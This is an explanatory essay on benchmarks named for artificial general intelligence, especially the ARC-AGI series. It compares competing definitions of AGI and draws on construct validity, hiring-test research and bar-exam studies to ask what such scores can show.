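# Benchmarks named for artificial general intelligence, and whether ordinary work should be the test of the name

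## What AGI means and why a test's name matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth of human ability, in contrast to programs that do one thing well, such as playing chess. Researchers agree on little beyond that. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could take over almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book instead emphasized systems that learn to solve problems they had no knowledge of when they were built. The term therefore had two meanings almost from the start, one about usefulness and one about learning, and much of the argument over how to test for AGI still reflects that difference.

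Some AI tests now have "AGI" in their names. The best known is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle and game tests started by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019 and run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In September 2026 an OpenAI model came close to a perfect score on the third test in the series, and that same month executives at OpenAI and Nvidia spoke of AGI as having arrived. But ARC Prize said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that such a score does not prove AGI.

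### The vocabulary of benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for years one of the most popular, consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. On a test like this, a model that answers 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly scores 90%. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) instead bases its scoring rule on the number of moves a player needs to get through an unfamiliar game, so two systems that both finish the game can get different scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, issued in January 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks especially to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but says that they cannot meet every aim of evaluation.

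Models are tested inside a harness, the software that sets their tools, their memory between requests and their view of the task. The harness can change a score substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting in two harnesses. It scored 62.7% in one that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% in one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues compare counting a harness's help as the model's intelligence to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the parts around it, and because nobody uses the model without them. The survey *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, claiming that the harness now determines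 what a score means.

A score also means little without a human baseline, the result people get on the same tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level of each game at the median number of moves among players who completed it. This excludes players who failed the level, so the baseline reflects a typical successful player, a somewhat higher bar than a typical player. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions and tools as the machine. Such choices determine what "human-level" means. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes common faults in human baselines, including small samples of whoever was available and different sets of questions for people and models.

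A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU is a standard example. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records that several leading models passed 90% and that the developers of newer ones, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, reported no MMLU score. It cautions that a developer may also leave out a benchmark for reasons of cost or strategy.

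In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 0 when the top models' scores are well separated and near 1 when chance alone could explain their order. Suppose the best model scores 93% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 91%. By default, the formula replaces the number of questions with its square root, here 100, so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. The standard error is then about 3.8 percentage points, R is about 0.52, and the index is about 0.76, which the researchers class as high saturation. If the fifth-best model had scored 70%, the index would be practically zero. The researchers found that 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they measured were saturated.

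A saturated benchmark is no longer useful for ranking the leading models. This differs from models reaching human level, although news reports can easily confuse the two. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a benchmark can still separate models after they have all passed the human baseline. Models can also bunch together at a low score, which the researchers call stagnation. Saturation therefore doesn't show whether the models have the ability named in the benchmark's title.

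### Three definitions of AGI

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by the achievement each requires. Most of the dispute over tests involves three of these achievements: learning, work, and range of abilities.

ARC Prize takes the first view, on which a system is AGI if it can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". If two players become equally good at a card game, one after three rounds and the other after three thousand, a test of skill ranks them level, but Chollet's definition ranks the first far ahead. He formally defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* leaves finished skill out of the definition because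 a developer with unlimited data can "buy" skill at a task, which hides how well the system handles anything new. For the same reason, the foundation rejects the work-based definition as "an incorrect measure of intelligence", though it grants that automating work is a useful goal.

That definition comes from OpenAI, whose Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It sets no conditions on how the system became competent or how much its training cost. Surveys of experts often use a similar term, high-level machine intelligence, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This bar is lower because the system only has to match a typical worker. According to Aguilera Briones, someone would have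 to specify the boundaries of occupations, the quality of the work, the amount of supervision, the cost and the time before anyone could apply the Charter's definition. In OpenAI's later statement of principles, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it.

The third definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), counts a system as AGI once it equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of intelligence testing, and combines the results into an "AGI Score". It leaves out physical skills and specialized job knowledge, and it states that the score does not directly predict automation. It also argues that economic value is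 a poor guide to generality, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. A well-educated adult would meet this standard but fail the one in OpenAI's Charter, because no one person outperforms other people at most of the work in an economy.

A hypothetical system called Clerk shows how much depends on the choice of definition. A company has trained Clerk job by job, on thousands of hours of recorded work for each, and the jobs it covers account for more than half of all wages. It does every one of them unattended and better than the people who used to do them. Clerk is AGI by the Charter's wording. But it needs many thousands of rounds to learn a new card game that a ten-year-old picks up in a few, so it fails ARC Prize's definition. It also can't tell which of two notes is higher, because it has no hearing, or recall the plot of a film from last weekend, because it forgets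 everything outside its job files overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues include tasks of both kinds, so Clerk fails their definition too.

A defender of the Charter could object that jobs change, so a system this slow to learn would not stay ahead of people for long. But the company could retrain Clerk every month, and the Charter does not settle whether a machine that depends on monthly retraining is still "highly autonomous". More experiments on Clerk would not resolve the dispute, because everyone in it already agrees about what Clerk can do.

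The definitions also disagree about real systems. Aguilera Briones asked which kinds of definition would support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on learning or on a profile of abilities. Under the definition based on work, it could not be judged without evidence that the systems had replaced labor. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are probably out of date, but the disagreement among the definitions remains. Two weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed,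 dates AGI to the first large language models, which were general long before they performed well.

Some critics conclude that a test of AGI has nothing to measure. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term has no precise meaning, that it refers to no particular technology, and that people mostly define it to suit their own economic arrangements. Their examples include the Charter and a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that "artificial intelligence" does not name a coherent set of technologies either. Toner (2026), a writer on AI policy, takes the milder view that "AGI" once pointed people in roughly the same direction but now makes different listeners imagine different things.

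The objection is strong against announcements that give nobody anything to check. The two executives' statements of September 2026, for example, named no definition, test or threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The objection is weaker against a claim tied to one stated definition. Anyone can check whether Clerk learns card games as fast as a child, whatever the motives of the people who chose learning as the standard. Hanna and Bender's argument still supports the narrower demand that anyone who uses the term say which definition they mean, and a test does not meet that demand just by having "AGI" in its name.

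### Two questions about the name

Many people who hear of a score never see the tasks behind it, so they rely mostly on the test's name to understand what the score means. "98.6% on a set of turn-based puzzle games" and "98.6% on ARC-AGI-3" describe the same result, but only the second suggests that AGI is 1.4 points away. Does the name give readers a false idea of what the test measures?

ARC Prize has a reasonable defense of the name. It says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between present AI and AGI, which a test can do without being able to certify AGI. If a system cannot learn a simple game about as efficiently as people do, then by the foundation's own definition it is not AGI. Success shows much less, because the definition covers any skill a human can acquire and the games test only a few. The name is therefore more appropriate when systems score low than when they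 score high. But the foundation has not always been so careful. Its page on the series calls ARC-AGI "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence", and a reader who saw a nearly perfect score could fairly conclude from this that the progress is nearly complete.

The other question is whether ordinary work is the right test of the name. What might be called the job-performance standard tests a claim of general intelligence by whether the system can do ordinary human jobs. A more modest version, the first-day standard, requires only what an apprentice or new employee manages on the first day with normal instruction. These standards appeal partly because most people know what a day's work looks like and can judge it without a theory of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues, who favor cognitive tests, acknowledge that such tests cannot replace trials on the actual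 workflows for which a system is intended.

Clerk is the problem case for the job-performance standard because it passes with skill its developer gave it through training. The first-day standard may be harder to pass this way. A new employee has to learn an unfamiliar workplace from a few explanations and a demonstration or two, so the standard tests learning as well as work. Clerk would probably fail it in any job outside its training.

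## What would make a test's name accurate

Whether the test is a first day at work or a set of puzzle games, an observer can only infer general intelligence from behavior. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI benchmarks existed, because they cannot directly observe anxiety or intelligence in people either. They call the hidden quality a construct. Construct validity is the strength of the case for reading a test score as a measure of that construct.

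### Construct validity

In their classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) hold that the question of construct validity arises whenever no outcome or collection of tasks fully defines the quality a test is supposed to measure. If a teacher only wants to know whether pupils can spell the 500 words on a list, testing a sample of those words is enough, but this doesn't work for "verbal ability" because no list of tasks fully defines it.

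Their main example is an imaginary test, X. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures show no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 means that they do so perfectly.) A researcher who only wants to predict sweating can use that number without interpreting it. But a researcher who calls X a test of anxiety has to consider other explanations. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. So the researcher collects more facts. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, whereas a test of ambition probably would correlate with them. None of these facts is conclusive alone, but together they make "anxiety"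 a much better name than "ambition".

The example works because psychologists already had some idea of what anxiety goes along with. Cronbach and Meehl call these expected connections a nomological network, and they argue that people with different networks cannot rely on the same validation. One researcher might use "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on others, while a second also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can then persuade the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness and persuade the first that it doesn't.

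The evidence that makes the hypothetical system Clerk AGI under OpenAI's Charter is nearly irrelevant under ARC Prize's definition, so a test of AGI can be valid only for a stated definition. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that separates the loose concept people argue about, the precise definition a test-maker picks from it, the test, and the resulting scores. The name "ARC-AGI-3" connects a score to the loose concept and leaves out the definition.

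Cronbach and Meehl also warn against simply calling a test "valid". They prefer to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant. The share relevant to creativity is therefore between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more useful than a yes or no.

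### Evidence for the label "AGI"

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies the standard kinds of validity evidence to tests of AI agents. One kind concerns whether the tasks cover the whole construct or only the part that is easy to score. Cronbach and Meehl say the proper method is to define the full set of possible tasks and sample from it systematically. For the Charter's definition, that would mean listing the work done in an economy, which someone could at least try to do. ARC Prize's definition would require a list of every skill a human can acquire, and nobody has one.

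Scores should also rise with related measures and stay independent of unrelated ones. If a benchmark measures how efficiently systems learn, its high scorers should need fewer examples than other systems to learn an invented language. If their scores depend mainly on practice with similar puzzles, "puzzle practice" would be a more accurate name. Cronbach and Meehl add that if a passing influence changes scores greatly, a score is weak evidence of how someone typically behaves. By that reasoning, the 36-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses limits what either score can show about the model.

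The demand for independence is hard to apply to a construct as broad as AGI. Anxiety should have little to do with social class, so a strong correlation between social class and scores on test X would count against it as a test of anxiety. It is less clear what general intelligence should be unrelated to. If almost any ability may count as part of it, almost any positive correlation will seem to confirm the name. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct too loose to yield checkable predictions cannot support a claim about a test.

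The remaining kind of evidence is whether the scores predict what they should outside the test, an outcome called a criterion. For the Charter's definition, the obvious criterion is job performance. Whether that is also a fair criterion for the other definitions is disputed. Defenders of a learning test could argue that if its scores fail to predict job performance, job performance may be the wrong criterion. This argument can be reasonable, because a test can become more trustworthy than the standard people first used to check it. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if a child scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, a psychologist would trust the score and look for what had misled the teachers. But Cronbach and Meehl also say that psychologists would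 have discarded the test if its scores had not agreed with teachers' judgments to begin with.

### Can a finite set of tasks stand for general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no benchmark of the usual kind can measure general ability. Its title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. He walks through rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. The researchers compare benchmarks for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" to this museum because each is a limited and somewhat arbitrary collection whose name implies that it covers everything.

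They examine two influential benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, which one of its creators described as an attempt to map the whole world of objects. Its categories, which range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", came almost unchanged from an English word database that other researchers had built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and 1% from China. GLUE is a set of English-language tasks. Its creators informally surveyed their colleagues, received 30 proposals, and cut these to eight or nine, mostly for practical reasons such as licensing. Names like these affect what companies say about their products. When a Microsoft model beat the human baseline on GLUE's successor in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

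Raji and colleagues set AGI aside and discuss only narrower claims, but if their argument is sound, it should apply at least as strongly to a name that covers more. Part of their argument criticizes how people choose the tasks. The evidence for this part is good, but a more careful designer could fix the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, took their ten abilities from a theory of cognition instead of a survey of friends. Raji and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that no finite set of tasks could ever be enough, so adding more tasks would not help.

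The best reply to the objection that a benchmark is only a finite sample is that every test for people is one too. A driving examiner watches a learner for half an hour and licenses them to drive for life. An intelligence test takes an hour or two. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions. If being finite disqualified a test, nobody could measure anything broad in people or machines.

This reply refutes the claim of impossibility. However, the designer of a general intelligence test can't draw tasks at random from a known population, as a pollster can with voters. The examiner relies instead on the fact that a person who handles six junctions well will probably handle the seventh. A machine's success on some tasks may not predict its success on similar ones as well as a person's does. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reports that in 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest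 model, solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent problems of the same difficulty. A human programmer who had solved the first ten would have solved most of the others. GPT-4 had probably memorized the older solutions, at least in part, so its success on them was weak evidence that it could solve the recent ones.

A theory of human abilities does not remove the difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues use a theory that groups tasks by how human scores vary together, and someone would have to show that machines' scores vary together in the same way. Psychologists often skip such work too. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown because few researchers have tried to quantify it. Both fields should meet the same standard, so this gap in psychology does not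 excuse a weak benchmark. Raji and colleagues' remaining point is that whoever gives a test a broad name should show that its tasks represent the tasks left out. They would reserve benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as adversarial testing and error analysis.

### Right answers and how a system reaches them

Even a perfect sample of tasks would test only behavior. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible hour-long conversation. Whenever someone speaks to it, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and gives the next line. It would talk like an ordinary person for the whole hour, but only by looking up its replies. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence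 and that its behavior alone could not reveal this.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, objects to concluding that a system is generally intelligent because it passed a test that a generally intelligent system would pass. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. It is like concluding that it rained because the street is wet, when a street cleaner could have wet it. Roitblat applies the point to the original ARC-AGI, whose puzzles ask for the rule that turns one colored grid into another. Developers could generate all the grid patterns that fit the test's constraints, pay people to label each one with its rule, and have a model report the labels, in which case the people would have done all the reasoning.

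Nobody could carry out that plan in full. A grid of 30 by 30 cells in ten colors can be filled in 10⁹⁰⁰ ways, and although the constraints exclude nearly all of them, they probably still leave far too many to label by hand. Block's machine is even less practical. But developers could use a more practical version of the same trick by training a model on a very large number of artificial puzzles built from the same few ideas, and a high score by itself would not show whether they had. Simple flaws in a test can also let a model pass without the ability being tested. Caban cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking test.

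Roitblat goes too far, however, in saying that correct answers on benchmarks are of no value for inferring general intelligence. A doctor who infers measles from a rash also reasons from effect to cause. The inference isn't logically certain, but it is good if few other things cause that kind of rash. Cronbach and Meehl's method works in the same way, by ruling out rival explanations one at a time. The strength of the inference therefore depends on how many ways there are to pass without the ability and how likely each one is. Secret, unfamiliar problems leave fewer such ways than published ones. Researchers can also study how test takers reach their answers. One psychologist did this with a US Navy aptitude test and found that it involved two different abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning.

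Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine in Block's example lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behavior rather than its internal processes. If he is right, a thorough enough test of behavior might reveal that the machine lacks intelligence.

How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Roitblat grants that when people want a computer to play chess or find cancer in an X-ray, they don't much care how it does so. Someone who defines AGI by the work a system can do can take the same attitude, provided the system keeps performing when the work changes. But someone who defines it by learning has to care how the system reached its answer, because the same right answer may come from quick learning or from long practice.

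### What hiring tests predict

Employers have long wanted to know whether a short test can predict months or years of work. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarized 85 years of research on the question. They compared hiring methods by how closely applicants' results correlated with later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. For tests of general mental ability they reported a correlation of 0.51, based on a meta-analysis of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Only work samples, in which applicants perform part of the job, did slightly better, at 0.54. The correlation for a trial period on the job was lower, at 0.44.

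Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered many of these estimates in 2022 and explain why in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The main reason is that a standard statistical correction was often far too large. If a company hires only applicants with high scores, its employees all have similar scores, and the correlation between score and performance looks weaker among them than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the company had rarely hired on the basis of that test, so hiring had not narrowed the range of their scores much.

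| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Squaring the correlations shows that ability scores would account for about 26% of the differences in job performance at 0.51, and about 10% at 0.31. Sackett and colleagues also report a later analysis of 113 studies from this century, which found a correlation of 0.23. In *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran defend the older corrections and deny that the true correlation is much lower than the older estimate. Sackett and colleagues reply to similar critics that large corrections would make sense only if companies had typically hired a small share of applicants using something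 very close to the test under study, which they find implausible.

On the revised figures, the best predictors of job performance are mostly methods designed for a particular job. General tests predict it less well, which should worry anyone who hopes to use a test of general intelligence in place of evidence about work. Values also vary widely around the averages, with the middle 80% for structured interviews running from 0.18 to 0.66. General ability tests seem better at predicting learning. Sackett and colleagues still consider them the best choice for jobs with long and expensive training, although as of 2023 nobody had rechecked those estimates for the same statistical error.

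### The bar exam in people and in machines

These correlations don't automatically carry over to AI systems. Test scores predict people's performance because some of the same qualities contribute to both. Passing the bar exam, the licensing exam for US lawyers, usually requires careful reading, the ability to apply a rule to new facts and months of disciplined study. Those qualities are also useful in legal practice, so the exam can be informative even though lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

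A language model can pass the bar exam for other reasons. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, points out that people take the exam closed-book, while a model trained on an enormous amount of text in effect takes it open-book. AI Snake Oil adds that the exam overemphasizes subject knowledge, which is just what language models are good at. Roitblat notes more generally that training can remove the correlations that give a human test its meaning. For example, a large vocabulary suggests something about a child's ability, but a model's vocabulary reflects its developers' choices.

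In 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Martínez found that this comparison relied on a February sitting dominated by people who had already failed the exam. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers, and that its essays scored at about the 15th percentile among those who passed. Newer models are much stronger, but the argument about shared causes doesn't depend on a low score. Even if a model got a perfect score, we would still need separate evidence that it could do a lawyer's job.

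The bar exam is a weak example because it may not predict much in people either. *Putting the Bar to the Test*, by Scott, Goggin and colleagues, compared Nevada bar results with ratings of new lawyers by supervisors, peers and judges. Nevada Lawyer (2023) reports that the relationship between multiple-choice scores and rated effectiveness was "negligible, although positive". Judges' ratings correlated modestly with the written parts. However, everyone in the study had been admitted, so the range of scores was narrow, and the study can't show how people who failed would have performed. An older experiment avoided that problem. Klein (1983), in *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills*, gave 485 bar applicants a two-day test of basic legal tasks and found that it measured skills similar but not identical to those in the exam. The contrast between people and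 machines is clearer for general ability tests, which correlate moderately with job performance in people.

Exam scores might predict performance among machines for reasons specific to machines. Perhaps better training improves both exam results and legal work, so that the model with the higher score is usually the better assistant. Only a comparison across many AI systems could show this. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested 35 model configurations on routine office tasks, such as extracting figures from spreadsheets and databases, and found that rankings on standard benchmarks predicted the results poorly. This is only weak evidence about jobs, because Roig works for a company that sells AI software to businesses and his office tasks are themselves a benchmark.

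### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 20 of 100 AI systems can do a certain job. When all 100 take a test for the job, 18 of the capable systems pass, but so do 8 of the other 80. Of the 26 systems that pass, 18 can do the job, so a system that passes has a 69% chance of being capable, compared with 20% before the test.

Now suppose developers train their systems to the test, and 40 of the 80 incapable systems learn to pass without becoming capable. The number of passes rises to 58, but still only 18 of those systems can do the job, so the chance that a passing system is capable falls to 31%, even though the questions are the same and the capable systems are no worse. The correlation between passing and being able to do the job falls from 0.73 to 0.32, about the same as the revised figure for general ability tests in people.

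Training for a test doesn't always have this effect. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction between coaching that improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score and coaching that improves only the score. If the 32 additional systems that learned to pass had also learned the job, 50 of the 58 passing systems, or 86%, would be capable. So showing that a developer trained for a benchmark isn't enough to dismiss the result; someone also has to check how the system performs outside the test.

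A fail remains informative in every version of the example. Before training, 2 of the 74 failing systems could do the job, or about 3%. After training that improved only the scores, 2 of 42 could, or about 5%. Training to the test makes a high score a much less reliable sign of ability, but has far less effect on the reliability of a low one.

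## What the tests named for AGI ask of a machine

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test so that practice would help as little as possible. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) presented 1,000 of these puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private.

### Grid puzzles with hidden rules

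A typical puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The solver then gets a new grid and has to draw its partner from scratch, which includes deciding how large it should be. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts at each answer, and the organizers later cut this to two.

In one of Chollet's examples, several small shapes are scattered over the first grid of each pair, and the second grid shows only one of them. A solver might first guess that the rule picks the shape nearest the top, then try color when another pair contradicts that guess. Eventually the solver notices that the chosen shape always appears more often than any other. The solver then counts the shapes in the new grid and draws only the most common one.

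The puzzles need no language and no facts about the world. Chollet tried to limit them to what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic concepts that children acquire very early. These include the idea that an object still exists when something covers it, counting up to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry. He wanted to give people and machines the same starting point. He conceded that psychologists still disagree about what knowledge is innate, so he could not be sure the puzzles had captured it.

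He also had little evidence about how well people do. He wrote that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation puzzles without training, but his test group was three people with high IQs, and each puzzle had been solved by at least one of them. Two later testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), cites a New York University study of 40 of the easier puzzles, in which online workers solved about 84% on average. She thinks people would probably score lower on the harder sets.

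A more serious flaw in the first version was that programs could solve some of its puzzles by brute force. Most of the successful programs in a 2020 competition simply tried huge numbers of combinations of basic grid operations. The winner solved only 20% of the private puzzles, but the teams together solved 49%. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) concluded that computing power alone might solve nearly half the puzzles, without the kind of reasoning the test was meant to measure. The organizers had also used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and given contestants about 10,000 scores on them. Contestants could learn a little about the hidden puzzles from each score by changing a program and seeing whether it did better.

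In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on the first version at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. By then Chollet and his colleagues had spent three years working on a replacement.

### What the second version made harder

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids and the hidden rules but combines several ideas in each puzzle. In one, the solver has to crop the picture to a frame, resize some colored objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. In another, the solver stacks shapes on the left or the right depending on a cue such as the color of their outlines. Some puzzles contain a code. A red rectangle with two holes might mean that every shape with two holes should become red, and a green one with three holes that every shape with three should become green. In other puzzles, the place of each new object depends on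 where the last one went, so the solver can't skip ahead.

The human testing was much better this time. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people, paying each $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 per correct puzzle. A puzzle stayed in the scored sets only if at least two people had solved it, which is the basis for the claim in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that "Humans can solve 100%" of the test. That is true of the participants collectively, but individually they solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, so a machine that scored 70% would probably beat the average person while remaining well below "100% human".

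Chollet and colleagues also asked participants about their jobs, mathematical background and skill at puzzles. None of these clearly predicted their results, so the researchers infer that the test measures general problem-solving instead of specialized skills. Cronbach and Meehl recommended this kind of evidence, since a test of general reasoning shouldn't depend on someone's profession. But the result for puzzle skill doesn't fit the inference well, because people who are good at puzzles should do better on a test of general problem-solving, especially one made of puzzles. Perhaps people judge their own skill badly, in which case their other answers are weaker evidence too.

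In May 2025, no leading model scored above 5% on ARC-AGI-2. By the end of that year, a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%, and the test's makers had begun to suspect that models were overfitting, or learning the test instead of the ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a clue from another version of Gemini 3. The puzzle files represent colors as digits, and the researchers gave the model only the digits, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colors. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the puzzles' standard color code.

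This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI material in training, which is unsurprising, since hundreds of the puzzles are public. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the exposure helped or tell whether it was deliberate. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes how the effect could become large. A developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. A private puzzle may then closely resemble one the model has already practiced, even if nobody leaked it.

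### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The standard prompt for an AI model includes little more than the fact that it is playing a game and should win.

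A game of this kind might show a small blue shape in a maze, a gray outline on the far side and a yellow bar along the bottom. The player presses a key. The blue shape moves up one step and the yellow bar gets shorter, which suggests that the player controls the shape and has a limited number of moves. Other keys move it in other directions. When the shape passes over a white cross, it turns 90 degrees. The player notices that the gray outline matches the blue shape except for the direction it faces, and guesses that the goal is to turn the shape to match and move it there. The guess is right, and the next level begins, with two crosses and a locked door.

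The player in this example had to explore, form a model of how the game worked, decide what the goal was and plan a route. *ARC-AGI-3* names these as the four abilities being tested. The grid puzzles mainly required forming a model, because they supplied all the evidence in advance and made the goal clear.

The designers could not use letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things or conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game needed at least six levels, and the later ones combined ideas from the earlier ones. After the introductory level, a player pressing keys at random should win no more than once in 10,000 tries. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs.

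Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and rely mostly on different ideas, so practice on the public ones helps less. The foundation doesn't count scores on the public games as evidence of progress. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves. It also found that a harness developed with a few public games in mind raised one model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

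The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and let each person try each game only once. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with a median time of 7.4 minutes. A game qualified if at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed every level. The foundation again describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that individual results varied on the public games. All ten players completed one game, while only two of 14 completed another. Across all 25 public games, players completed every level in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%, and these were the easier games.

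### How moves become a score

On the earlier tests, the score was the percentage of puzzles solved. ARC-AGI-3 also takes into account how many moves the player used. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of moves the AI system made, the technical report gives the score for a completed level as

S = (the smaller of 1.15 and *h*/*a*)²

A system scores zero on a level it doesn't finish. If the human baseline for a level is 30 moves and the system takes 50, it is 60% as efficient as the baseline, and its score is the square of that, 36%. If it takes 60 moves, twice the baseline, it scores 25%.

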